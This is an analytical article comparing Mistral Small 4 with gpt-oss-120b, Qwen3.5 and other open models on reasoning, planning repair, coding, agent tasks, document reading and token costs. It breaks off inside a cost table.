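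Models that behave very differently can also get the same score. A model with 35% right answers, 65% wrong answers and no abstentions gets −30, and so does one with 10% right, 40% wrong and 50% abstentions. Artificial Analysis described Small 4's result as a lower hallucination rate than its peers', which suggests that it abstained more often when it would have been wrong, not that it answered more questions correctly. Either way, Small 4's unaided answers on specialist facts of this difficulty are more likely to be wrong than right, so it needs documents or a search tool to draw on.

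### Repairing faulty planning problems

An academic study tested Small 4 on a different kind of reasoning. Planning programs search for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal, and they need an exact description of what each action requires and changes. Researchers write these descriptions in the Planning Domain Definition Language, or PDDL. For example, loading a parcel into a truck has the precondition that both are in the same place, and the effect that the parcel is in the truck. Without that precondition, the planner will allow a parcel to be loaded into a truck that is somewhere else.

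In *LLM-Only PDDL Domain Repair with Open-Weight Models*, Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher (2026) asked 14 open-weight models and GPT-4o to propose repairs to twelve PDDL domain descriptions from planning competitions, in which preconditions and effects had been randomly added or deleted. One prompt contained only the faulty description, so a model had to infer the intended rules from the names of the actions and their conditions. The other added example plans, some that should work and some that should fail at a particular step.

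Because the researchers know which changes introduced the errors, they can compare the proposed repairs with the true ones. Precision is the share of proposed repairs that are true ones, recall is the share of true repairs that the model found, and F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

A model that proposes four repairs and finds two of the three true ones has a precision of 0.50, a recall of 0.67 and an F1 of 0.57. The researchers also report the share of example plans that behave as they should after the repair. Each pair of numbers in the table is the F1 followed by this pass rate, averaged over the twelve descriptions.

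| Model and setting | Faulty description only | With example plans |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 4, reasoning off | 0.13 / 0.15 | 0.09 / 0.11 |
| Mistral Small 4, high | 0.41 / 0.36 | 0.44 / 0.50 |
| gpt-oss-120b, medium | 0.53 / 0.50 | 0.49 / 0.57 |
| gpt-oss-120b, high | 0.37 / 0.40 | 0.15 / 0.09 |
| gpt-oss-20b, medium | 0.42 / 0.27 | 0.23 / 0.26 |
| gpt-oss-20b, high | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.41 / 0.55 |
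| Nemotron 3 Super, medium | 0.43 / 0.33 | 0.34 / 0.48 |
| Qwen3 32B, default | 0.47 / 0.50 | 0.22 / 0.23 |
| Qwen3 32B, reasoning on | 0.40 / 0.58 | 0.11 / 0.11 |
| Phi-4, default | 0.04 / 0.10 | 0.00 / 0.07 |

Reasoning raised Small 4's F1 more than any other model's in the study. Without it, Small 4 had the second-lowest F1 on both prompts, ahead of only Phi-4 and behind Mistral's 14-billion-parameter Ministral 3. Part of the contrast comes from the settings, since Small 4 does not reason by default, while gpt-oss-120b reasons at medium effort. Comparing the models only at their default settings would make Small 4 look much weaker than it is.

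At its high setting, Small 4 performs in the same range as its rivals. With only the faulty description, it scores slightly below Nemotron 3 Super and further below both gpt-oss models at their best settings. With the example plans, it scores above Nemotron 3 Super and Qwen3 32B, and gpt-oss-120b at medium effort is the only model in the table with a clearly higher F1. The Qwen3 models date from April 2025, so these results don't show how Small 4 compares with Qwen3.5.

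More reasoning does not help every model. With example plans, the F1 of gpt-oss-120b fell from 0.49 at medium effort to 0.15 at high effort. Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher point out that reasoning over many long plans can use up a model's context window. They count an answer as empty if it is still missing or unreadable after three retries, so some low scores may reflect failed responses rather than bad repairs. They also ran each description only once per setting, so a difference such as 0.44 against 0.41 means little. The original descriptions are public, so a model may have seen the correct versions in training.

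Even at its best, Small 4 does worse than a conventional repair program that uses no language model. That program has an F1 of 0.49 and satisfies every example plan by design, while Small 4 satisfies half of them. The strongest models in the study find the true repairs far more often, with an F1 of up to 0.87 for GLM 5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. But a repair is correct only if all the example plans behave as they should, and the highest average pass rate was 0.92, from DeepSeek V4 Pro.

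## How well does it write code and carry out multi-step tasks?

In the one independent test that covers both models, Mistral Small 4 does about as well as gpt-oss-120b on self-contained programming problems. It falls behind on tasks that take many steps. On terminal tasks, gpt-oss-120b succeeds about a third more often than Small 4, and Qwen3.5 122B nearly twice as often. The gaps are wider in simulated customer service. Mistral presents Small 4 as a replacement for Devstral, its line of coding models, but Small 4 keeps up with Devstral only when reasoning is switched on.

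Artificial Analysis ran three tests of coding and multi-step tasks for version 4.0 of its index. Dataconomy republishes the scores for Small 4 and the Qwen models, and Design for Online republishes those for the other models. Devstral 2 (123 billion parameters) and Devstral Small 2 (24 billion) came out in December 2025 and have no reasoning mode.

| Model | SciCode | Terminal-Bench Hard | τ²-Bench Telecom |
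|---|---|---|---|
| **Mistral Small 4, reasoning** | **38.0%** | **17.4%** | **41.2%** |
| **Mistral Small 4, non-reasoning** | **28.1%** | **10.6%** | **18.4%** |
| gpt-oss-120b, reasoning | 38.9% | 23.5% | 65.8% |
| Qwen3.5 122B, reasoning | 42.0% | 31.1% | 93.6% |
| Qwen3.5 122B, non-reasoning | 35.6% | 29.5% | 84.5% |
| Qwen3.5 35B A3B, reasoning | 37.7% | 26.5% | 89.2% |
| Qwen3.5 35B A3B, non-reasoning | 29.3% | 10.6% | 86.3% |
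| Devstral 2 | 33.1% | 18.9% | 24.9% |
| Devstral Small 2 | 28.8% | 16.7% | 23.4% |

### Self-contained programming problems

Mistral bases its main coding claim on LiveCodeBench, which collects new problems from the competition sites LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces so that models are less likely to have seen them in training. Mishra reads Mistral's chart as showing a score of 64 for Small 4 and 63 for gpt-oss-120b. Even on 1,000 problems, each score would have a standard error of about 1.5 points, so a one-point lead would mean little.

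Nobody outside Mistral appears to have reproduced Small 4's LiveCodeBench score. Artificial Analysis used to run that benchmark on most models but dropped it from its index before Small 4 came out.

Artificial Analysis, however, independently measured gpt-oss-120b at 87.8%, according to Design for Online, almost 25 points above the 63 on Mistral's chart. Mistral may have used newer and harder problems, in which case Small 4 faced them too and the comparison could still be fair. Or Mistral may have run gpt-oss-120b at a lower reasoning effort than Artificial Analysis did, which would make Small 4 look better by comparison. Mistral AI's release post gives neither the problem set nor gpt-oss-120b's effort setting, so the gap between Small 4's 64 and gpt-oss-120b's 87.8 doesn't show that Small 4 is 24 points worse.

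SciCode is a better basis for comparison, because Artificial Analysis ran it on all of these models. It consists of 288 programming tasks that scientists drew from 80 laboratory problems in 16 disciplines (Artificial Analysis, *Terminal-Bench Hard Benchmark*). With reasoning, Small 4 scored 38%, less than a point (two or three tasks) below gpt-oss-120b. Qwen3.5 122B scored 4 points higher than Small 4 (Dataconomy, *Qwen3.5 122B A10B (Reasoning)*, 2026). The standard error on 288 tasks is about 3 points, so even that lead could be due to chance.

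The SciCode results are therefore consistent with Mistral's claim that Small 4 roughly matches gpt-oss-120b, though SciCode tests scientific code rather than competition puzzles. Small 4's size brings no visible benefit on this test. Dataconomy's *Qwen3.5 35B A3B (Reasoning)* (2026) reports 37.7% for that model, which has less than a third of Small 4's total parameters. Turning reasoning off lowers Small 4's score by about 10 points, compared with 6 for Qwen3.5 122B.

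### Work in a terminal

Terminal-Bench Hard gives a model a task and a command line. The model must run commands and use the results to choose the next ones until it finishes. The tasks cover software engineering, system administration and data processing. An early mistake can ruin the steps that follow, which is one reason a model that writes good short programs may still do badly.

Small 4 scored 17.4% with reasoning and 10.6% without. All the published scores are multiples of 1/132, which fits 44 tasks with three attempts at each. If so, Small 4 succeeded in 23 of 132 attempts with reasoning and 14 without, compared with 31 for gpt-oss-120b and 41 for Qwen3.5 122B. With so few tasks, the standard error of Small 4's score is about 3 to 6 points, depending on how often repeated attempts at the same task have the same result. Chance could explain its 6-point deficit to gpt-oss-120b, but probably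 not its 14-point deficit to Qwen3.5 122B.

MEO Advisors' *Terminal-Bench Hard* (2026) ranks 79 models using Artificial Analysis's data from June 2026. It does not list Small 4, but the model's score of 17.4% would have placed it 54th, just above OpenAI's o4-mini (15.2%) and GPT-4.1 (13.6%). Among smaller open models, Gemma 4 31B (36.4%) and Qwen3.5 9B (24.2%) scored higher than Small 4, while Gemma 4 26B A4B (13.6%) and gpt-oss-20b (10.6%) scored lower. The highest-scoring model at the time, GPT-5.5, scored 60.6%.

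The nearest evidence for Nemotron 3 Super comes from another edition of the test. Wizwand's *Agentic Reasoning on Terminal Bench Core 2.0* (2026) lists 37.5% for Qwen3.5 122B, 31% for Nemotron 3 Super and 18.7% for gpt-oss-120b, with no score for Small 4. Nemotron 3 Super outscored gpt-oss-120b there, and gpt-oss-120b beat Small 4 on Terminal-Bench Hard, so Nemotron 3 Super is probably ahead of Small 4 too.

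### Repairing real repositories

SWE-bench is the best-known test of how well models work on existing code. A model receives a real problem report from an open-source project and has to change the code so that the project's tests pass. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 such problems that people have checked for fairness.

Nobody appears to have published a separate SWE-bench score for Small 4. Mistral gives none in the text of its release post or in its model card, although it recommends the model for automating software engineering and exploring codebases. The omission is odd because the makers of comparable models do publish one. OpenAI reports 62.4% for gpt-oss-120b, and Willison quotes Mistral's figure of 72.2% for Devstral 2.

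Vals AI comes closest to filling the gap with its composite Vals Index, which includes a subset of SWE-bench Verified. Mistral Medium 3.5 scored 64.7% on that subset and Mistral Large 3 scored 35.3%, according to Vals AI's *Mistral Medium 3.5* (2026). Small 4's overall score of 29.07% on the index should therefore partly reflect its ability to work on code repositories. But the index also covers other skills, such as financial analysis, so this score can't be treated as a SWE-bench result.

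Mistral's figure for Devstral 2 should not be used in place of a score for Small 4 either. Vals AI tested Devstral 2 on SWE-bench Verified and apparently measured 62.8%, about 9 points below Mistral's result. Vals AI's *Devstral 2* (2025) gives a margin of 2.16 points, as expected for 500 problems. SWE-bench results depend partly on the program that passes the model's commands to the computer, which may explain the gap between the two scores.

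### Does Small 4 replace Devstral?

With reasoning turned on, Small 4 is at least as good as Devstral 2 overall on the three tests in the table. It leads by 5 points on SciCode and 16 on τ²-Bench Telecom, and trails by 1.5 points on Terminal-Bench Hard, a difference of two attempts out of 132.

Without reasoning, Small 4 scores 5 to 8 points below Devstral 2 on all three tests. It also scores below Devstral Small 2, which has a fifth of its total parameters. The two nearly tie on SciCode, but Design for Online's *Devstral Small 2* lists the model at 16.7% on Terminal-Bench Hard, against 10.6% for Small 4. Developers who switch from Devstral to Small 4 and leave reasoning off, which is the default, will probably get worse results in a terminal.

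The merger can still save computation. Devstral 2 uses all of its 123 billion parameters for every token, about 19 times as many as Small 4 does, so Small 4 can write a lot of reasoning before it uses as much computation as Devstral 2.

Mistral published better evidence for Devstral 2 than for its successor, Small 4. It paid an outside company to have people compare Devstral 2's work with that of rival models in Cline, a coding assistant. Mistral reported that Devstral 2 won 42.8% of comparisons with DeepSeek V3.2 and lost 28.6%, but that the raters clearly preferred Claude Sonnet 4.5. Mistral described no such trial in its release post for Small 4.

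Small 4 may not be the natural successor to Devstral Small 2. On its *Devstral Small 2* page, Artificial Analysis suggests Mistral Medium 3.5 as the newer release to consider. Medium 3.5 scored 33.3% on Terminal-Bench Hard, nearly double Small 4's result, but like Small 4, it is far larger than Devstral Small 2.

### The harder coding tests of late 2026

Small 4 scores close to zero on the coding tests that Artificial Analysis adopted in the autumn. Opper, which sells access to many models through one service, rates models from 0 to 100 for different jobs. Its *Mistral Small 4 compared to other AI models* gives the model 0.0 for coding, based on FrontierCode 2.0 and Terminal-Bench 4.0.

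Artificial Analysis runs each of the 132 tasks in FrontierCode 2.0 and the 66 in Terminal-Bench 4.0 three times. One success in the 198 attempts at Terminal-Bench 4.0 would give a score of 0.5%, and the average of the two benchmarks would be about 0.3 even with a zero on FrontierCode. If Opper uses a plain average of Artificial Analysis's results, Small 4 failed every attempt at Terminal-Bench 4.0.

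The test is hard, but Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model, leads with 67.2% in Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 4.0 Benchmark*. Small 4's old rivals have also fallen behind. On version 5.0 of the index, where these tests make up the coding category, Artificial Analysis gives both gpt-oss-120b and Small 4 a total score of 4. The zeros are therefore little help in comparing the two models, but a developer with work this difficult needs a stronger model than either.

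### Customer service with tools

τ²-Bench Telecom simulates technical support for phone customers. The model can look up and change things in the company's systems, but some steps, such as changing a setting on the phone, are in the customer's hands. The model has to ask the simulated customer to carry them out, check what happened and continue from there. Success depends on whether the problem is solved at the end, however helpful the conversation sounds.

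This is Small 4's weakest result relative to its rivals. It solved 41.2% of cases with reasoning and 18.4% without, compared with 65.8% for gpt-oss-120b and 93.6% for Qwen3.5 122B. Even without reasoning, Qwen3.5 122B solved 84.5% in Dataconomy's *Qwen3.5 122B A10B (Non-reasoning)* (2026), about twice Small 4's score with reasoning. Mistral nevertheless advertises "best-in-class agentic capabilities" in the model card.

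General skill at long tasks doesn't seem to explain the gap. In Dataconomy's *Qwen3.5 35B A3B (Non-reasoning)* (2026), the smaller Qwen model scores 10.6% on Terminal-Bench Hard, the same as Small 4 without reasoning, yet it solves 86.3% of the telecom cases, against 18.4% for Small 4. Alibaba probably trained its models more heavily on conversations that involve tool use, perhaps on ones much like this public test. If so, the lead could shrink in a company's own support system, where the rules and tools are different. Both Devstral models also score below 25%, which suggests Mistral had given this kind of work less attention before Small 4 too.

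### Office work

GDPval-AA covers a wider range of jobs, with 220 tasks from OpenAI's GDPval dataset that span 44 occupations in nine industries. Artificial Analysis's open-source program, Stirrup, gives the model a command line and web access, and the model has to produce finished files such as reports, spreadsheets and diagrams.

In the version of the test used at Small 4's launch, Google's Gemini 3 Pro compared two models' work on the same task and scored the result as a win, a loss or a tie, according to the DeepLearning.AI article *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*. Small 4 had an Elo rating of 871, according to the launch summary that OKX reposted. The Elo formula uses Small 4's rating and a rival's to calculate the share of comparisons Small 4 should win, counting a tie as half a win.

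| Opponent | Opponent's Elo | Small 4's lead | Expected share of wins for Small 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 339 | +532 | 96% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 880 | −9 | 49% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 962 | −91 | 37% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 1,021 | −150 | 30% |
| Qwen3.5 122B | 1,130 | −259 | 18% |

Small 4 is far better than Small 3.2, whose files would almost never be preferred to its own, and it is practically level with the much larger Mistral Large 3. It loses most comparisons with its open rivals, but a customer who tried it and gpt-oss-120b on three tasks would often prefer Small 4's work on one. The best models were already far ahead in early March, when Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA Leaderboard* (2026) gave GPT-5.4 a rating of 1,667. Small 4 would be expected to win about 1% of comparisons against a model with that rating.

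These percentages are predictions, so Small 4's actual record against any one rival may differ somewhat. They also depend on a single AI judge, which might reward a polished layout over correct figures. Such judges can also favour models from their own family, but that should matter little here because the judge is a Google model and none of the models in the table comes from Google. Artificial Analysis uses a panel of judges in the current version of the test.

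Artificial Analysis's Agentic Index also allows a rough comparison on office work between Small 4 and Devstral Small 2, Mistral's 24-billion-parameter coding model. The index for gpt-oss-120b and for Qwen3.5 122B (62.4 in Design for Online's *Qwen*) is within 0.2 points of the average of the τ²-Bench score and the Elo score converted to a percentage. If the same relationship holds for Devstral Small 2, its Agentic Index of 20.1 and τ²-Bench score of 23.4% imply an Elo of about 840. This is only slightly below Small 4's 871, so most of the progress since Small 3.2 was already present in Devstral Small 2.

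Small 4 does far worse on AutomationBench-AA, a newer test of 657 tasks in simulated versions of business programs such as Gmail, Salesforce and Slack. Opper rates it at 0.5 out of 100 for work as an agent, a score that combines this test with Terminal-Bench 4.0. If Small 4 scored zero on Terminal-Bench 4.0, its AutomationBench-AA score is about 1%. Unlike the terminal test, AutomationBench-AA gives partial credit for each objective completed, but it gives no credit for a task if the model breaks a rule, such as changing a record it should have left alone. Small 4 must therefore have completed almost no objectives, or broken a rule in most of the tasks where it completed any.

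## How well does it read images and documents?

Mistral Small 4 answers questions about pictures about as well as the much larger Mistral Large 3, but far worse than Qwen3.5 122B. It is average at turning scanned pages into text. On a leaderboard from Nanonets, a company that sells document software, it ranks 15th of 29, behind a Qwen model with 9 billion parameters. Two articles say it beats GPT-4.1 on documents, but neither gives a score. It does rank above GPT-4.1 on the Nanonets leaderboard, but only because of one of its three benchmarks.

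### Answering questions and transcribing pages

To give a user the total from a photo of an invoice, a model has to find one number, and misreading the address does no harm. If the user wants the whole page as text, the model has to reproduce every line, keep the columns in order and put each number in the right table cell. This second task is called document parsing, which *OmniDocBench* (Ouyang, 2025) defines as extracting structured, machine-readable content from documents such as PDFs.

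A model can be good at one document task and poor at another. Gabburo, Baiamonte and colleagues (2026) tested 45 open-weight models on 13 document tasks in *Benchmarking Multilingual Document Understanding in Vision-Language Models*. Nanonets-OCR-s, a small specialist model, had the study's second-best score for copying out text (81.8) but scored only 19.7 for picking out names, dates and other entities. After the researchers controlled for each model's general quality, the average correlation between tasks fell from 0.66 to 0.09.

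Mistral AI recommends Small 4 for both document parsing and visual analysis, but its release post gives no score for either in the text.

### Questions about pictures

The main independent result is for MMMU-Pro, a set of questions from 30 academic disciplines that require understanding an image. Artificial Analysis' *MMMU-Pro Benchmark* describes it as an older test revised to remove shortcuts and make guessing harder. Artificial Analysis asks a model each of the 1,730 questions once. Each question has ten possible answers, so random guessing would score about 10%.

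Small 4 scored 57% with reasoning, compared with 56% for Mistral Large 3 and 75% for Qwen3.5 122B, according to the launch summary that OKX reposted. The one-point lead over Large 3 is about 17 questions and within the margin of error, since each score has a standard error of about 1.2 points. The gap to Qwen3.5 122B is about 310 questions. After the same correction for guessing as on GPQA Diamond, the scores are about 52% for Small 4 and 72% for Qwen3.5 122B.

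Mistral's own score for Small 4 is 60%, according to Mishra's reading of the chart. The two measurements roughly agree, unlike those for long documents. The best models are now far ahead, with Artificial Analysis listing GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Carbon at 89% in late November 2026.

Small 4 accepts images, but gpt-oss-120b and Nemotron 3 Super do not, so buyers who need image input can rule those two out, however far they lead on text tests. A text-only model can still work with scanned documents if another program converts them to text first, though it misses whatever the conversion loses, such as the shape of a chart. In GDP.pdf, Artificial Analysis's test on long professional documents, every model gets the extracted text, and models with image input usually get pictures of the pages too. Artificial Analysis reports the image test MMMU-Pro separately from its Intelligence Index, so Small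 4's launch score of 27 on the index did not reflect its ability to read images.

### The Nanonets leaderboard

Nanonets has a commercial interest in its leaderboard because it sells the top-ranked model, Nanonets OCR-3, which scores 85.9 and costs $10 per thousand pages. This matters less when comparing Small 4 with OpenAI's or Alibaba's models, since Nanonets makes none of them. Other organisations built two of the leaderboard's three benchmarks, and OCR-3 ranks only seventh on the one Nanonets built. Nanonets also publishes its code and lets readers compare each model's output with the correct answer.

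The overall score is the average of three benchmarks:

- OlmOCR Bench, from the research institute Allen AI, applies 7,010 pass/fail checks to pages from scientific papers, old scans and financial filings. One check might be whether a model keeps two passages in the right order.
- OmniDocBench, from OpenDataLab, has 1,355 pages from books, slides, exams, newspapers and other sources. It measures how far a model's text, formulas and tables differ from the correct versions.
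- IDP Core, from Nanonets, has about 2,000 invoices, receipts, forms and handwritten documents. It covers both transcription and questions about what a document contains.

Small 4 averages 71.5 on Nanonets' *Intelligent Document Processing Leaderboard*. The leaderboard does not include GPT-4o mini, but it includes two of OpenAI's later cheap models, GPT-5 Mini and GPT-5 Nano.

| Model | Overall | OlmOCR Bench | OmniDocBench | IDP Core |
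|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 9B | 76.7 | 77.2 | 76.7 | 76.2 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 75.2 | 69.9 | 82.5 | 73.3 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 72.5 | 75.4 | 67.6 | 74.5 |
| **Mistral Small 4** | **71.5** | **69.6** | **76.4** | **68.5** |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 71.2 | 61.2 | 79.6 | 72.9 |
| Ministral 8B | 69.5 | 58.7 | 78.3 | 71.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 68.0 | 49.4 | 79.9 | 74.7 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 54.8 | 35.2 | 63.4 | 65.8 |

Small 4's size brings no obvious advantage here. Qwen3.5 9B has less than a tenth of its parameters and beats it on all three benchmarks, though only narrowly on OmniDocBench. Mistral's own Ministral 8B beats it on two. Nanonets does not state whether it ran Small 4 with reasoning, so the model might score higher or lower in the mode Nanonets didn't test. Mistral also sells specialised document models under the name Mistral OCR.

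### Strengths and weaknesses

Scores differ widely between tasks, which the average does not show. In the table below, the first three rows come from OlmOCR Bench and the other four from IDP Core.

| Task | Small 4 | Qwen3.5 9B | GPT-5 Mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-column pages | 82.4 | 83.4 | 82.9 | 62.8 | 66.3 |
| Headers and footers | 41.3 | 48.8 | 25.5 | 37.6 | 32.1 |
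| Old scans | 36.5 | 46.8 | 41.1 | 19.6 | 37.6 |
| Text recognition, printed and handwritten | 57.4 | 65.5 | 73.0 | 65.0 | 75.6 |
| Fields from invoices, receipts and forms | 78.3 | 86.5 | 85.7 | 85.6 | 87.1 |
| Table cells and structure | 67.6 | 76.6 | 69.5 | 81.7 | 73.1 |
| Visual questions | 77.9 | 79.5 | 65.0 | 59.2 | 63.0 |

The rivals' scores in the first three rows are from Nanonets' *OlmOCR Bench* as of April 2026. Nanonets later revised the OlmOCR totals of the three closed models, so their scores in these rows may be out of date. Small 4's total stayed at 69.6, but the model fell from 10th to 17th as other models' scores rose.

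Small 4 handles multi-column pages well. The main difficulty with such pages is reading order, because a model that reads straight across mixes up sentences from neighbouring columns.

Small 4 can probably see headers and footers despite its low score in that category. OlmOCR Bench rewards models for leaving out page numbers and watermarks, which would interrupt the text, and this category seems to test something similar. That would explain why the powerful GPT-5.4 scored only 20.1 in April, while Mistral's much weaker Pixtral 12B scored 72.8. If so, Small 4 often copies text it should leave out, and clearer instructions or a clean-up program might help.

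Old scans are hard for every model. The best score in April was 51.9, from a specialist program called Datalab Marker, so Small 4's 36.5 is poor but ordinary for a general model. Nanonets reports that Claude's content filters blocked some old newspaper pages and historical documents, so its scores here understate how well it reads. For archives and historians, this row matters more than the overall average. Dasanaike, who built a separate benchmark for social scientists, argues that tests such as OmniDocBench contain too much clean, modern print and too little handwriting and damaged paper.

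Text recognition is a more serious weakness. In Nanonets' *IDP Core Bench*, only two of the 26 models with a working result score below Small 4's 57.4. The task mixes print, where leading models get over 98% right, with handwriting, where the best gets about 76%. Nanonets doesn't give Small 4's scores for print and handwriting separately, so the low result could come mainly from handwriting.

Small 4 also trails all four rivals by 7 to 9 points at extracting fields, such as the date or total on an invoice. This is probably the most important result for a company that wants to automate its paperwork. Nanonets warns that models invent names or dates for blank fields on handwritten forms.

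How well it reads tables depends on the document. It scores 84.0 on the tables in OlmOCR Bench but 67.6 on those in IDP Core, which include tables with many empty cells and no gridlines. Most models score below 55% on tables like these, according to Nanonets.

In Nanonets' *OmniDocBench*, the overall score is the average of three parts:

score = ((1 − text error) × 100 + table score + formula score) / 3.

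The text error is an edit distance, based on the number of characters that have to be added, removed or changed to correct the model's text. Small 4's error is 0.242, so its score is (75.8 + 75.1 + 78.3) / 3 = 76.4. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 Mini have lower text errors, at 0.167 and 0.138, which fits with Small 4's weak text recognition on IDP Core.

Visual questions appear to be Small 4's greatest strength. Its score of 77.9 is the fourth-highest on the leaderboard, well above Claude Opus 4.6 (64.4), but Nanonets may have changed how it scores this task, so the comparison may not be fair. Nanonets defines the IDP Core total as the mean of the four task scores. This holds for all ten models in an early Nanonets snapshot, which all score between 57 and 66 on visual questions. Nanonets added Small 4 later, and its task scores average 70.3, but its published total is 68.5. Several other later additions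 have similar mismatches, and many of them also score high on visual questions.

Comparing Small 4 with other late additions is safer. Of these, Gemini 3.1 Pro scores 85.0, Qwen3.5 9B 79.5, GPT-5.4 78.2 and Qwen3.5 4B 72.4. Small 4 still does well in this group. Its score can be high despite its poor transcription because most questions depend on only a small part of the page.

The summary on Small 4's Nanonets page leaves out the model's worst results. It lists table understanding (75.6) as the weakest task, followed by text extraction (75.8). The table figure matches the average of the table scores from all three benchmarks, but the text figure matches the OmniDocBench text score alone, so the summary omits the 57.4 for text recognition.

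### Did it beat GPT-4.1?

The claim appears in Stewart's *Mistral Small 4 Beats GPT-4.1 on Document Understanding*, an article on the hardware site CraftRigs. Stewart credits the result to the benchmarking site BenchLM.ai and describes the test as an independent measure of extraction, comprehension and reasoning across documents. Stewart's second article, *Mistral Small 4 Hype vs. Reality*, repeats the claim and adds that BenchLM.ai ranked the model 54th of 70 overall.

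Neither article gives a document score for either model, describes the test, names the documents or links to the result, so the claim is not usable evidence. The first also gets basic facts about the model wrong. It gives the context window as 128K tokens, half the actual size, and says a graphics card with 48 GB of memory can hold a 67 GB copy of the model.

The Nanonets leaderboard comes closest to testing the claim, and Small 4 leads GPT-4.1 there by 71.5 to 68.0. That lead comes entirely from OlmOCR Bench, where Small 4 is 20 points ahead. GPT-4.1 leads by 3.5 points on OmniDocBench and by 6.2 on IDP Core.

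Even the OlmOCR lead is uncertain. GPT-4.1's score on that benchmark fell from 55.5 in the early snapshot to 54.0 in April and later to 49.4, which lowered its overall score from 70.0 to 68.0. Nanonets also seems to have averaged the two models' April scores differently. OlmOCR Bench has eight categories, but the table shows only seven. GPT-4.1's 54.0 is exactly the mean of those seven, while Small 4's 69.6 is possible only if it includes the eighth, with a score close to 100.

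When both models are scored on only the seven visible categories of OlmOCR Bench, Small 4 gets 65.3 and GPT-4.1 gets 54.0. This correction shrinks Small 4's overall lead to about half a point, 70.1 to 69.5, and leaves Ministral 8B about half a point behind Small 4 too. Small 4 and GPT-4.1 are therefore roughly equal overall, though GPT-4.1 is better at extracting fields and Small 4 is better at multi-column pages. GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, and the newer GPT-5 Mini scores higher than both.

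### Documents in other languages

Gabburo and colleagues almost certainly did not test Small 4 in their November 2026 benchmark, which would otherwise be useful for European buyers because it has 23,146 examples in English, French, German, Italian and Spanish. The main results table shows the best model from each family, and the only Mistral model in it is Pixtral 12B, with an average of 51.4. That score doesn't indicate how well Small 4 would do, since Small 4 beats Pixtral by 25 points on the Nanonets leaderboard.

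Qwen3.5 122B averaged 67.4, close to the top score of 69.0 from Qwen3.6 27B. The Qwen models may have done well partly because Qwen3.5 122B wrote most of the benchmark's questions and reference answers. Gabburo and colleagues estimate that Qwen models score 7.8 points higher than others of equal size, and that the advantage is largest on tasks that reward wording or formatting close to the reference.

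Across the 45 open models, the average score was 55.7 in English, 52.5 in French and 50.6 in German, and larger models did not close the gap. Scores for copying out text were also 15.3 points lower on average for documents of several pages than for single pages.

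## Is it faster, terser and cheaper than its rivals?

Mistral Small 4 writes less than its open rivals of similar size, so it finishes tasks sooner and costs less per task. In March 2026 it used a third fewer tokens than gpt-oss-120b on the same tests, but it also scored lower. It generates text no faster than gpt-oss-120b, and in reasoning mode its answers take about 15 seconds to begin. Self-hosting it takes at least two H100 chips at standard precision, while gpt-oss-120b fits on one.

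### Fewer tokens, lower scores

Artificial Analysis counts every token a model generates in the Intelligence Index tests, including reasoning tokens. The March counts come from the launch summary that OKX reposted, and Artificial Analysis' *NVIDIA Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) gives the same count of 110 million tokens for NVIDIA's model. The last column multiplies tokens by active parameters as a rough measure of the computation used to generate the output.

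| Model, in reasoning mode | Index, version 4.0 | Output tokens (millions) | Points per million tokens | Computation (Small 4 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 4 | 27 | 52 | 0.52 | 1 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 | 78 | 0.42 | 1.2 |
| Qwen3.5 122B | 42 | 91 | 0.46 | 2.7 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 36 | 110 | 0.33 | about 4 |

Small 4 produced 33% less text than gpt-oss-120b, 43% less than Qwen3.5 122B and 53% less than Nemotron 3 Super. This supports Mistral's claim of shorter answers on a much wider set of tests than the three it chose. But Small 4 also scored 6 to 15 points lower than those models, so Mistral's claim of similar quality does not hold on the wider set.

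Small 4 also earned the most points per million tokens, but that ratio is a crude guide because judging by it alone would mean never using reasoning. With reasoning off, Small 4 scored 19 with about 4 million tokens, or nearly 5 points per million.

Turning on Small 4's reasoning adds 8 points and uses 48 million more tokens, or 0.17 points per million. Moving from there to Qwen3.5 122B adds another 15 points and uses 39 million more tokens, or 0.38 points per million. A buyer willing to pay for reasoning therefore gets more from Qwen's additional tokens than from Small 4's, at least before accounting for price.

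A model can also use fewer tokens because it gives up or goes wrong early in a task with many steps. Small 4 did poorly on such tasks, so this may partly explain its low token counts.

The best evidence for Mistral's claim comes from version 4.3 of the index, in use in the autumn. Artificial Analysis reports that Small 4 scored 11 using 54 million tokens. *GPT-5.6 Luna (max) vs. gpt-oss-120b (high)*, also from Artificial Analysis, lists gpt-oss-120b with a score of 12 using 84 million. Small 4 scored nearly as high with 36% fewer tokens, although both scores are low.

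### What the tokens cost

Mistral charges $0.15 per million input tokens and $0.60 per million output tokens, and reasoning counts as output. The 52 million tokens that Small 4 wrote for the March index therefore cost

52 × $0.60 = $31.20.

Without reasoning, the same tests would have cost about $2.40 in output.

The models' costs differ much more than their token counts when the same calculation is done for the rivals, using their prices from later in the year. The median price of gpt-oss-120b across its providers is also $0.60 per million output tokens, so its 78 million tokens cost $46.80. Artificial Analysis' *Nemotron 3 Super 120B A12B* gives a price of $0.90, for a total of $99. Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.5 122B A10B* gives a price of $3.20, so a buyer who pays by the token would spend $291.20 on Qwen, more than nine times Small 4's bill, for its 15-point lead.

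These sums leave out the input, which can cost more than the output. On version 4.3 of the index, gpt-oss-120b's 84 million output tokens cost about $50, but the whole run cost $122. A model working as an agent receives the task's history again at every step, so a long task can involve far more input than output.

OpenAI's smaller gpt-oss-20b costs about half as much as Small 4, at $0.07 for input and $0.30 for output in Artificial Analysis' *gpt-oss-20b*. It scored only about 3 points lower than Small 4 in March.

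### Cost and time per task

Artificial Analysis now publishes a cost per task, which covers input, reasoning and answers at the provider's prices. It calculates this for each test, then averages the results using the tests' weights in the index. The figures below are from version 5.0, in November 2026. The medians are for open models of 40 to 150 billion parameters.

| Measure | Mistral Small 4 | gpt-oss-120b | Median |
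|---|---|---|---|
| Index score | 4 | 4 | 4 |
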